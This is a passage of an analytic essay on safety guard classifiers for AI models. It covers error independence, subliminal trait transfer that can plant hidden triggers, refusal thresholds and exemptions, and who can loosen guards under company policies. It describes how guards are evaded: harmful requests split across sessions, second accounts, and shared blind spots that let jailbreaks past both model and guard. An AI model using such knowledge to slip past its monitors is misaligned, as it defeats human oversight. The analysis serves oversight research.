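Unlike the other inputs, an account's history gives the guard facts that the model may not have. Each request in a series can look harmless alone while the series adds up to something dangerous. *Magnet* (2026) argues that guards fail in such cases because they keep no record from one session to the next, and that they should track what a user has gradually obtained instead of inferring intent from any single session.

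*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a guard that kept up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and gave them to a classifier along with each new one. Detection improved in simulated histories of 10 to 400 queries. The method assumes that the company can trace all of a user's queries to that user, an assumption that fails if the user opens a second account.

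The leading developers are moving in this direction. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had added activation classifiers to its safeguards for GPT-5.6 and improved their handling of context across conversations for its newer Astra model. OpenAI also runs detection offline, after the conversation ends.

A longer memory reduces users' privacy and can prolong the effects of the guard's mistakes. A false alarm normally affects only one prompt, but if the guard stores it, it can count against the user for months.

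### Who receives the findings

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), these systems scan for misuse, including use that may further violence. OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police. Canadian police allege that the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

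O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that people at the company had reviewed the account and had not found the credible and imminent planning that its rules required for a referral. OpenAI had since changed those rules, she wrote, and would refer the same account today. She also said that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

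Companies can't send the police every alarming conversation without seriously damaging privacy, and nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. But the software did produce a warning, which went to the developer, and the developer decided under its own rules whether to tell anyone else. Ministers learned the details from the company afterwards.

A legislature can seek out information on its own initiative. A committee of the United States Congress can subpoena documents, question officials under oath, and publish what it finds. The executive often resists, and the disputes can last for years, so this power is weaker in practice than it sounds. Still, the legislature chooses what to investigate and can put its findings before voters, who may care even if the executive does not. A guard has no way to request documents it hasn't been given, and the developer decides where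 its scores go.

Another difference is that Congress demands documents from the body it is supposed to restrain, whereas a guard collects information about users and the model.

The guard's records could nevertheless reveal something about the developer. Suppose the guard blocks 500 of every million exchanges, but only 200 after the developer changes the threshold, while the distribution of scores stays the same. Anyone who could see both the scores and the blocks would know that the developer had loosened the rule. But outsiders can see them only if the developer shares the records.

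## Do separate training data or separate authors make a guard's errors independent?

Besides giving a guard a different view of the conversation, a developer can train it on separate data or have separate people build it. Both measures make the guard less likely to fail on the same requests as the guarded model, but neither makes their errors independent, because the guard and the model usually still have a lot in common.

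### Where guards come from

What a guard has in common with the model depends mainly on the base model its developer started from, the training examples, the labels that mark each example as harmful or harmless, and the policy behind the labels.

Anthropic makes its guards by training its own models on new examples. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned their first prototypes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later versions from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had a model write training examples from the company's rules and invent new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones. They got harmless conversations from outside contractors instead of using customers' data. Cunningham and colleagues used the same method to make newer guards from Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and some smaller internal models. Those guards protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

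Other developers have combined base models, training data and labels differently. Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta built *Llama Guard* (2023) on Llama 2, using prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had published. Llama models wrote the answers, and Meta's own testers labelled them. For *ShieldGemma* (2024), Zeng, Liu and colleagues at Google had people label examples that language models had written. Han, Rao and colleagues at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI built *WildGuard* (2024) on a base model from Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the training examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) lets whoever runs it supply a written policy as part of the input.

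| Guard | Base model | Source of examples | Source of labels | Author of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, later Claude 3.5 Haiku | A model without refusal training; contractors for harmless text | The rule that each example was meant to illustrate | Anthropic |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, and smaller internal models | Same method | Same method | Anthropic |
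| Llama Guard | Llama 2 | Anthropic's published prompts, with answers from Llama models | Meta's testers | Meta |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | Mostly language models | Human raters | Google |
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B | Mostly language models, with some text from people | GPT-4 | Allen Institute for AI |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss | OpenAI has given few details | OpenAI has given few details | Whoever runs it |

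How separate a guard is depends on which model it guards. Llama Guard shares a base model with Llama 2 but not with Claude. WildGuard and GPT-4 have different base models, but GPT-4 labeled WildGuard's training examples as harmful or harmless. A harmful request that GPT-4 mistakes for harmless could therefore get past both.

More data doesn't solve that problem. Suppose a labelling model regularly mistakes one kind of coded request for small talk, and such requests make up 2% of all harmful ones. A guard trained on its labels will learn to let that 2% through, and a million more examples labelled by the same model will reinforce the mistake. Random labelling errors do less damage because they tend to cancel out over many examples.

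### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A guard can also inherit traits from training examples that contain no visible mistakes. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. If the student came from the same base model as the teacher, it often became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base.

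There is a mathematical reason to expect this, and a simplified version is short. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same internal numbers, and the teacher's trait comes from adding a small change d to them. On some unrelated input, this shifts the teacher's output by about J·d, where the matrix J measures how the output responds to each internal number. One step of training the student to copy that output, with squared error as the loss, changes the student's numbers by

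s = η·Jᵀ·J·d

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

s·d = η·|J·d|²

which can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, copying the teacher never moves the student away from the trait, and usually moves it closer. A student that starts from different numbers has a different J, so the guarantee is lost.

Researchers dispute how easily this happens in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The effect vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student learned from a wolf-loving teacher under a ChatGPT-style instruction. It mentioned wolves in about 98% of its answers with that instruction,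 and in less than 1% with Qwen's usual one.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They think the effect grows with anything that constrains how the student fits the data, including a small add-on. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest add-on did so 87% of the time. Penalties on large changes and more examples also strengthened the effect. This is awkward for a guard's developer, because small add-ons, penalties and large datasets are all standard practice.

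The trait can be more complex than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes teachers trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students with the same base model, trained only on number sequences, then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. If a guard picked up a hidden trigger like this, ordinary tests would probably miss it. However, the experiment shows only that such transfer is possible. The students copied the teacher's probabilities for each next token, and a student that learned only from the finished text needed 50 times as many examples for a weaker effect.

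A different base model gives a good deal of protection. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer unrelated questions. A student with the same base model, trained on those answers, improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a student from another model family, Nemotron, went from 9.8% to 9.5%.

The protection is not complete. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students of biased teachers with control students in small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the two had started from different random numbers and seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points, though one of those students gained 61 points.

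Ordinary prose may transmit more between model families than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which preferences passed between families through answers to everyday instructions, even after filtering. Later researchers traced this to faint hints in the text, which people and language models could often find. Guards train on prose, so these experiments are closer to their situation than experiments with numbers are.

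None of these teams used a safety guard as the student, so nobody has shown that a guard becomes lenient this way. But part of the training of Anthropic's 2025 output classifier resembles the experiments. Sharma and colleagues trained it on

loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + (error in predicting harm, summed over tokens)

where λ sets the weight of the first part. That part trains the guard to imitate the example text, which came from a model that had no training to refuse. If the writer and the guard share a base, some of the writer's readiness to comply could in principle come along. The second part pushes hard the other way, since it penalises the guard for every harmful example that it scores as harmless, so any inherited leniency would more likely survive in the kinds of request that the examples don't cover.

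Inherited leniency would also be hard to find by testing for one suspected trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhao and Zhong found that a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75% of 900 comparisons, some related or rival trait gained more than the teacher's own. A test showing that the guard had not inherited leniency about one poison would therefore not rule out leniency about another.

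### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Using separate authors is an older idea. In N-version programming, several people or teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. The hope is that people who work apart will make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether programs written by different people make independent errors. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed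 its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on some tests, eight programs failed together. The average failure rate was 0.07%. If all 27 programs had failed at that rate independently, the chance of eight failing together on any of the million tests would have been less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, and when they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were very similar.

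Separate authorship greatly reduced failures in this experiment, although the result is often described as showing that it failed. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a majority vote of three programs had an average failure rate of 0.004%, so voting removed about 94% of the failures. The usual calculation, which assumes independent failures, would have predicted a rate of at most 3 × 0.0007², or about 0.00015%. The system failed more than twenty times as often as that.

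Knight and Leveson replied about five years after their first results, because advocates of the method had kept attacking those results. Most of the critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. They argued that a casual process with classroom programmers had caused the shared failures, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments. The students had already done their own testing before the 200 tests, which were only meant to confirm that a program was fit for the experiment.

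The critics also pointed to a UCLA study in which six programs had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. In their own experiment, programs had often failed on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated and sometimes sat in different parts of the code. Establishing that a guard is independent therefore requires comparing what it and the model do on the same requests, because the two could fail together even if their code and training had no flaw in common.

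Another objection was that two programs might fail together but give different wrong answers, so a vote would pick neither. This is at least arguable for a missile system, although Knight and Leveson thought a system that produces no answer when it needs one has also failed. The objection doesn't apply to guards, because a guard can be wrong about a harmful answer only by letting it through, so two guards that fail together on one make the same error.

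Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their 27 programs. A group led by David Eckhardt at NASA reached the same conclusion with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 tests. A more careful process might do better, but its advocates would need data to show it. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of the most demanding systems, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to let engineers take it for granted.

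Cost used to limit the method, since five versions cost about five times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if one language model writes all the versions, they effectively have one author.

### Faults in the specification

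Separate authors who work from the same specification also share its faults. If the specification for the missile system had given the wrong rule for identifying a threat, 27 careful students would have written that rule into their programs. The comparison program would have contained the same error, so the tests would not have detected it.

Knight and Leveson wrote that programs need separate specifications to have any chance of avoiding common design faults. One earlier team had written two formal specifications independently and checked them against each other mathematically before anyone wrote a program. In another experiment, the programmers worked from three specifications in different languages, but Knight and Leveson called that independence "syntactic only" because one person had written all three.

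A guard's policy specifies what it should catch. Suppose a developer's rules for chemical weapons leave out a new route to a nerve agent. Examples that a model writes from those rules will leave it out too, as will translated and paraphrased copies. A second guard built by a different team on a different base model will have the same gap if it gets the same rules. The guarded model may also have it if its refusal training follows the company's idea of what is dangerous. A guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard makes it easy to try a second policy from a different author, although two copies with different policies would still share a base model and its weaknesses.

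The tests can share the fault too. Knight and Leveson suspected that mistakes natural for programmers are also natural for the people who design the tests. Sharma and colleagues used language models to list what a harmful answer would contain and to grade answers against those lists, which let them grade far more answers than experts could. But if the grader and the guard both miss a dangerous step because they come from similar models, the answer counts as harmless and the shared mistake doesn't appear in the results.

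### Different companies, similar mistakes

A developer could try to avoid all this by buying a guard from another company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models from different companies differ. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

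On the multiple-choice questions, they looked at cases where two models were both wrong and measured how often they had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected if wrong answers were random | Extra agreement if the company is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace (349 models) | 42.3% | 12.7% | 6.6 points |
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33.3% | 2.2 points |

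The last column comes from a regression that also controls for accuracy and, on HuggingFace, for shared architecture, which added another 7.6 points. Two models from the same company agree more on their mistakes, but the difference is small compared with how much all models agree. On Helm, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Using both models would have given a customer almost no independence on those questions.

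More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 points more often, more than twice the effect of sharing a company. On HuggingFace, accuracy had a smaller effect than a shared company or architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. The questions' difficulty explained little of this, and the cause is still unclear. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how similar the mistakes of today's much more capable models are.

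Models also overrate the answers of models similar to them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, scores rose with similarity even after the team controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found a simple mechanism for this on Helm. When a judge makes the same mistake as another model, it marks the wrong answer as right.

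Some evidence suggests that a different labelling model helps. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, stronger models trained on labels from weaker ones improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. Much, but not all, of that pattern disappeared once the team controlled for the gap in accuracy.

We should be careful about applying these results to guards, because the questions test general knowledge and reasoning, not the ability to recognise harm. Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A guard and a model that both miss a harmful request have always made the same mistake, so this measure would be 100% whether or not their errors were independent. For guards, we need to know how often both miss the same request.

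For yes-or-no decisions, Goel and colleagues' measure reduces to an older one called error consistency:

k = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Here c is the share of cases where both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share we would expect from their accuracies if their errors were independent. A k of 0 means they agree no more than chance, and a k of 1 means they are always right or wrong together. In the earlier example, a model and a guard each miss 1% of harmful requests, all from the same hard 2%, and the same 0.5% gets past both. Then c is 99%, e is 98.02%, and k is about 0.49. The joint miss rate is fifty times what independence would give, even though that k looks moderate.

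### The missing measurement

No developer appears to have published that comparison for a guard and the model it guards.

The closest evidence is a result from Sharma and colleagues. On a set of jailbreaks kept out of the guard's training, the model alone refused 14% of attempts, and the model with its guard refused over 95%. So out of every 100 attempts, the guard stopped at least 81 of the 86 that the model would have answered. To check independence, we would also need to know how many of the other 14 the guard would have caught by itself.

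For these attacks, however, it hardly matters. Two layers can't both miss more often than the better one misses alone, so if their miss rates are p1 and p2,

(joint miss rate) / (p1·p2) ≤ 1 / (the larger of p1 and p2)

Because the model misses 86% of these attacks, the rate at which the guard and the model both miss can be at most 1/0.86, or about 1.16, times the product of their separate miss rates. Correlation between their errors can therefore raise the joint rate only slightly. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' view that the strength of the classifier mostly determines the strength of the whole system.

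The limit is much looser when both layers are good. If each misses 1%, the joint miss rate can be up to 100 times the product of the two rates. Shared errors can therefore raise the joint rate by the largest factor once a developer's model has become good at refusing. If Kim's and Goel's results carry over to harm, that is also when the errors are likely to be most alike.

### What a fully separate guard would still lack

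A developer could hire an outside firm that starts from another company's base model, collects its own examples, has its own experts label them and writes its own policy. The new examples would cover requests that the model's training had missed. A different base would remove most of the hidden traits that a shared base would pass to both the guard and the model, and a second policy could include dangers that the developer had overlooked. The guard and the model would still both fail on some of the hardest requests, just as the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students failed on some of the same inputs, but this is probably about as much independence as engineering can provide.

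Once the outside firm hands over the guard, the guard's separate origins don't prevent the developer from raising the threshold. The firm's engineers may dislike the change, but they don't run the guard, and they may be hoping for another contract.

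## To whom does the guard answer, and who can switch it off?

When a developer raises the threshold of a guard that an outside firm built, the firm's engineers may object, but the developer doesn't have to give them reasons. Whether it has to give anyone reasons is a matter of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens proposed a narrower meaning for that word than good conduct in general, which is how people often use it. On his definition, an actor is accountable to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office, if the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

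For Bovens, the consequences can be fines, a forum's veto over the actor's decisions, or public disgrace, which Edith Cresson suffered as a European commissioner accused of nepotism. But some consequence has to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Transparency isn't enough for Bovens either, because a company can publish a long report that no particular body has the job of examining.

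A guard classifier can't be accountable in this sense. A developer could train one to give a reason for each block, which might help someone review its decisions. But the guard has no stake in whether the reason is true, and retraining or deleting it would be a repair rather than a penalty it had reason to avoid. A virologist who wants to know why the guard blocked her question has to ask the people who wrote its policy, set its threshold and decided who is exempt.

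### The refusal budget

A guard's threshold depends on its refusal budget, which is the number of harmless requests its developer will let it block. For their 2025 chemical-weapons guard, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding certain limits on false alarms. One limit was that in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the guarded system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more multi-turn queries than the model did without a guard.

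In symbols, the team looked for the threshold t that gives

the largest share of attacks caught at t, provided that the share of harmless traffic blocked at t ≤ b

where b is the budget. The data can show what each value of b would cost in missed attacks, but somebody at the company has to choose b.

Anthropic's published refusal figures have fallen a long way:

| Guard | Refusals per million | What the figure measures |
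|---|---|---|
| Prototype that testers attacked for over 3,000 hours (2025) | About 440,000 | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved version, also covering several kinds of weapon (2025) | About 17,400 | False alarms in Claude.ai traffic |
| Chemical-weapons version (2025) | About 3,800 | Extra refusals compared with the unguarded model |
| Older two-classifier design, in the 2026 comparison | About 730 | Share of production queries refused |
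| Production system (January 2026) | About 500 | Share of production queries refused |

The prototype refused 44% of traffic, which no company could impose on ordinary customers. No tester found a universal jailbreak for it, which is the best-known result from 2025. Sharma and colleagues' other main result, a 0.38% rise in refusals, came from the chemical-weapons version, which they tested with automated attacks instead. They were open about this, but a reader who combines the two results will wrongly conclude that one guard achieved both.

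Comparing 3,800 with 500 also exaggerates the drop in refusals. The first figure is based on 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the second on a month of traffic to a different model. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their systems on the same measure, the older design refused 0.073% of queries and the new one 0.050%, a drop of about a third. An intermediate design without a probe refused only 0.036%.

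A lower refusal rate can come from a better classifier or from a higher threshold on the same classifier, and the second lets more harm through. Suppose a guard scores a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. These numbers are invented:

| Threshold | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges blocked | Total blocked | Harmful exchanges let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,700 | 95 | 3,795 | 5 |
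| 0.7 | 1,400 | 85 | 1,485 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 70 | 470 | 30 |

If the developer allows up to 3,800 blocks, it can set the threshold at 0.5, and the classifier misses five harmful exchanges. If it allows only 500, it has to raise the threshold to 0.9, and the same classifier misses 30. Customers would see fewer refusals and might reasonably conclude that the guard had improved.

Anthropic's guards improved between 2025 and 2026, since testers found serious vulnerabilities less often in the newer designs. But a developer with a better classifier can either keep the old refusal rate and catch more attacks, or catch as many attacks as before and wrongly refuse fewer customers. An outsider who knows only the refusal rate can't tell which the developer chose.

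Anthropic accepted more false alarms for Fable 5 by widening the guard's "safety margin", which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as requests that the guard blocks even though they are probably harmless. The margin was much larger than at any earlier launch. It is meant to ensure that an attacker who gets slightly past the guard reaches only these requests, which are unlikely to do damage. Amazon researchers reported a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, which led to its suspension in June 2026. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure.

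January's low budget and June's wide margin may each have been right for the model in question. A biological weapon or a major cyberattack would harm people who never used Claude, while a false alarm takes up some of a programmer's time. But neither the programmer nor the possible victims had a say in how to weigh these harms. The US government pressed for a fix in June, and Anthropic worked closely with it on the new classifier. Otherwise, Anthropic decided how tightly the guard should limit Anthropic's own product.

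### One model with two sets of safeguards

Setting the threshold above a guard's highest possible score has the same effect as switching the guard off. A developer can also do this for only some users. On the same day in June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic says that both share one underlying model.

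Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, while Fable 5 gives attackers no such unique ability. If that is right, almost all the difference in danger between the two products comes from safeguards that Anthropic can add or remove.

There are good reasons for such exemptions. A security engineer and a criminal may use the same words to ask a model to find flaws in a piece of software. A guard that classifies only the text has to treat them alike, so it either helps the criminal or obstructs the engineer. Someone who checks identities and employers can tell them apart. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for such exemptions. Under it, the company would judge how trustworthy a partner was and whether the intended use was beneficial, and this vetting would serve as a "compensating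 control", a safeguard that makes up for relaxing another.

Safety testers need exemptions for a different reason. If a guard blocks their questions, they learn something about the guard but little about what the model could do for someone who got past it. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off. People who build guards also need unguarded answers. Sharma and colleagues used them as the standard for judging how much harmful detail an attacker had extracted.

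An exemption is still risky because it can amount to switching the guard off for part of the traffic, and even a small share of harmful requests sent that way can outnumber those the guard misses. Careful vetting should keep that share very low, but customers are vetted in advance, whereas a guard scores every exchange. An honest customer may later hire a dishonest employee or lose a password. Monitoring after the fact, which Anthropic's 2024 plan included, can catch some of this.

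Who grants the exemption matters as much as how well applicants are vetted. Police who want to search a house generally need a warrant from a judge, who doesn't work for them. A company that wants a less guarded model applies to the developer, which may also want the company's business. The developer may still decide well, but for it to be accountable under Bovens's definition, someone else would have to be able to ask why one applicant got an exemption and another did not.

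### Why a guard can't have tenure

A guard has nothing like a judge's tenure, and its developer would be foolish to give it any, because attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks. Anthropic's 2024 plan was to update its classifiers regularly and retrain them quickly when someone discovered a new attack. The June 2026 repair took less than three weeks from the government's order. A guard that nobody could alter would have kept missing the reported technique.

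A developer can easily loosen the guard by the same method that allows quick repairs. Sharma and colleagues count it as an advantage that a developer can respond to new threats by editing the written rules used to generate the training data. But if the developer moved the purification of restricted chemicals to the permitted list and repeated the training, the new guard would allow such answers as reliably as the old one blocked them. Replacing a judge leaves the statutes and precedents in place, whereas retraining can change the guard and its rules at the same time.

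The developer can change the guard at will, which makes the guard useful against attackers but also prevents it from restraining the developer. One way around this would be to let the developer tighten the guard freely and require someone else's consent to loosen it. However, a retrained classifier may catch more of one attack and less of another, so it isn't always clear whether the new version is tighter or looser. Someone would have to test each new version to determine whether it needed consent.

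### Promises that their author can amend

A developer can instead promise in public not to weaken its guards, and such promises can have an effect. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models that passed certain levels of capability. According to Anthropic (2026), this pushed the company to develop its input and output classifiers, because it needed them to meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible, since safety staff can point to a published requirement when other work competes for the same engineers.

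The same policy also shows that a company can drop a promise it has made. Anthropic once described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that this implied a pause if the measures weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without that commitment.

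Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. That left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Governments had been slow to regulate. More capable models would also need some safeguards that no single company could provide. The research institute RAND, for example, had judged its highest standard of security for a model's weights "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

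Williams and Freund accept most of these arguments. They disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since the admission would trigger expensive measures. They stress that the rewrite did not lower any existing safeguards.

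But a developer would most want a precommitment to hold when competitors are moving faster. The old policy made an exception for that case. In the first version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and in the second it could also do so if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers had missed or discounted these clauses, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting those readers.

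Anthropic makes a more specific promise about guards in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It commits to keeping classifier guards against chemical and biological weapons "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Anthropic can therefore retrain the guards, but it can't make them generally weaker than the first ones. However, the company doesn't define "robust" with a number, and its 2025 guards ranged from a prototype that refused 44% of traffic to a version that added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The same sentence of the policy allows exemptions for trusted users.

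The policy sets no such minimum for guards against hacking. Yet Anthropic describes the safeguards on Fable 5, which deal largely with hacking, as the strongest it has ever applied. A company can evidently run a strict guard that it never promised to run, and can later relax it without breaking any commitment.

### Who would notice?

When a precommitment is only a public promise, the cost of breaking it depends on whether anyone finds out. Suppose that loosening a guard is worth 3 to a developer, in whatever units it uses, and that it would lose c in trust and business if people found out. If they find out with probability d, the developer does better to keep its promise only when

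d × c > 3

If c is 10, a company that rewrites a public policy loses the full 10, because everyone can read the new text. If it quietly raises a threshold and outsiders have a one-in-five chance of noticing, it loses only 2 on average. The promise therefore deters changes to its wording more than changes to the guard. The February rewrite suggests that even a sure loss of trust may not be enough to deter a company, since Anthropic went ahead and, as Williams and Freund report, some people did lose confidence in its commitments.

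Several parts of the July policy raise the chance that someone will notice. At least 200 employees receive the full text of the company's Risk Reports, which describe its safeguards and appear every three to six months. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were good.

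Bovens would count some of this as accountability, because he includes voluntary obligations and informal consequences. He also notes that ombudsmen and auditors usually can't enforce their findings and depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister. Anthropic's reviewers and employees can likewise expose a problem, but they then depend on the board, customers or a government to act on it.

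Inside Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to release models, interprets the policy when it is unclear, receives reports of breaches and proposes amendments. Montesquieu would have objected to giving one person so many of these tasks. Anthropic has reduced the danger by letting staff send their reports to someone else, and by requiring that any complaint about the officer go to a board member.

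The ways to weaken a guard differ a good deal in how much they demand of the company:

| Change | What it takes | What limits it under the July policy |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | A new number | The floor on robustness, for chemical and biological guards |
| Exempt a user | A decision to trust that user | Nothing specific to guards, since the policy permits exemptions |
| Retrain on looser rules | An edited list, new examples and a training run | The same floor |
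| Remove the floor | A proposal from the chief executive and the officer, and approval by the board | Consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic created |

If the company departs from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, it promises to track the change and report it, usually in the next report, which may come months after the guard has changed.

Amending the policy takes longer than changing a threshold, but Anthropic still issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as the one in April that let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report. In July, however, the company reduced the number of staff guaranteed the full text of those reports, from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the material was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Anthropic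 must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn that a promise has been dropped until the day it stops applying.

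## Does separate institutional control turn a guard into a check?

Anthropic's executives and directors can rewrite the company's promises about its guards without the agreement of anyone outside. Engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago with software for submarines and spacecraft, because the organisation that wrote a program could also decide whether it was good enough. They had someone else check the program and worked out in some detail how separate the checker has to be.

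### Three kinds of independence

IEEE, a professional body for engineers, publishes a standard called IEEE 1012 for checking that software matches its specification and meets its users' needs. In the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) defined independent checking by three tests:

- Technical independence: the checkers took no part in developing the software. They form their own view of the problem and use their own tools, or test any shared tools for faults that could hide errors.
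- Managerial independence: the checkers belong to a separate organisation and choose what to examine. They report to the developers and to the program's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial independence: someone other than the developers controls the checkers' budget, so the developers can't divert the money or threaten to.

IEEE (2025) has since revised the standard. NASA's software handbook lists the same three tests. Separate training data and separate authors help a guard pass only the technical test. The other two tests resemble Madison's demands about appointment and pay.

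IEEE then graded five common arrangements:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
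| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not the people who wrote the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working alongside the people who wrote it | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

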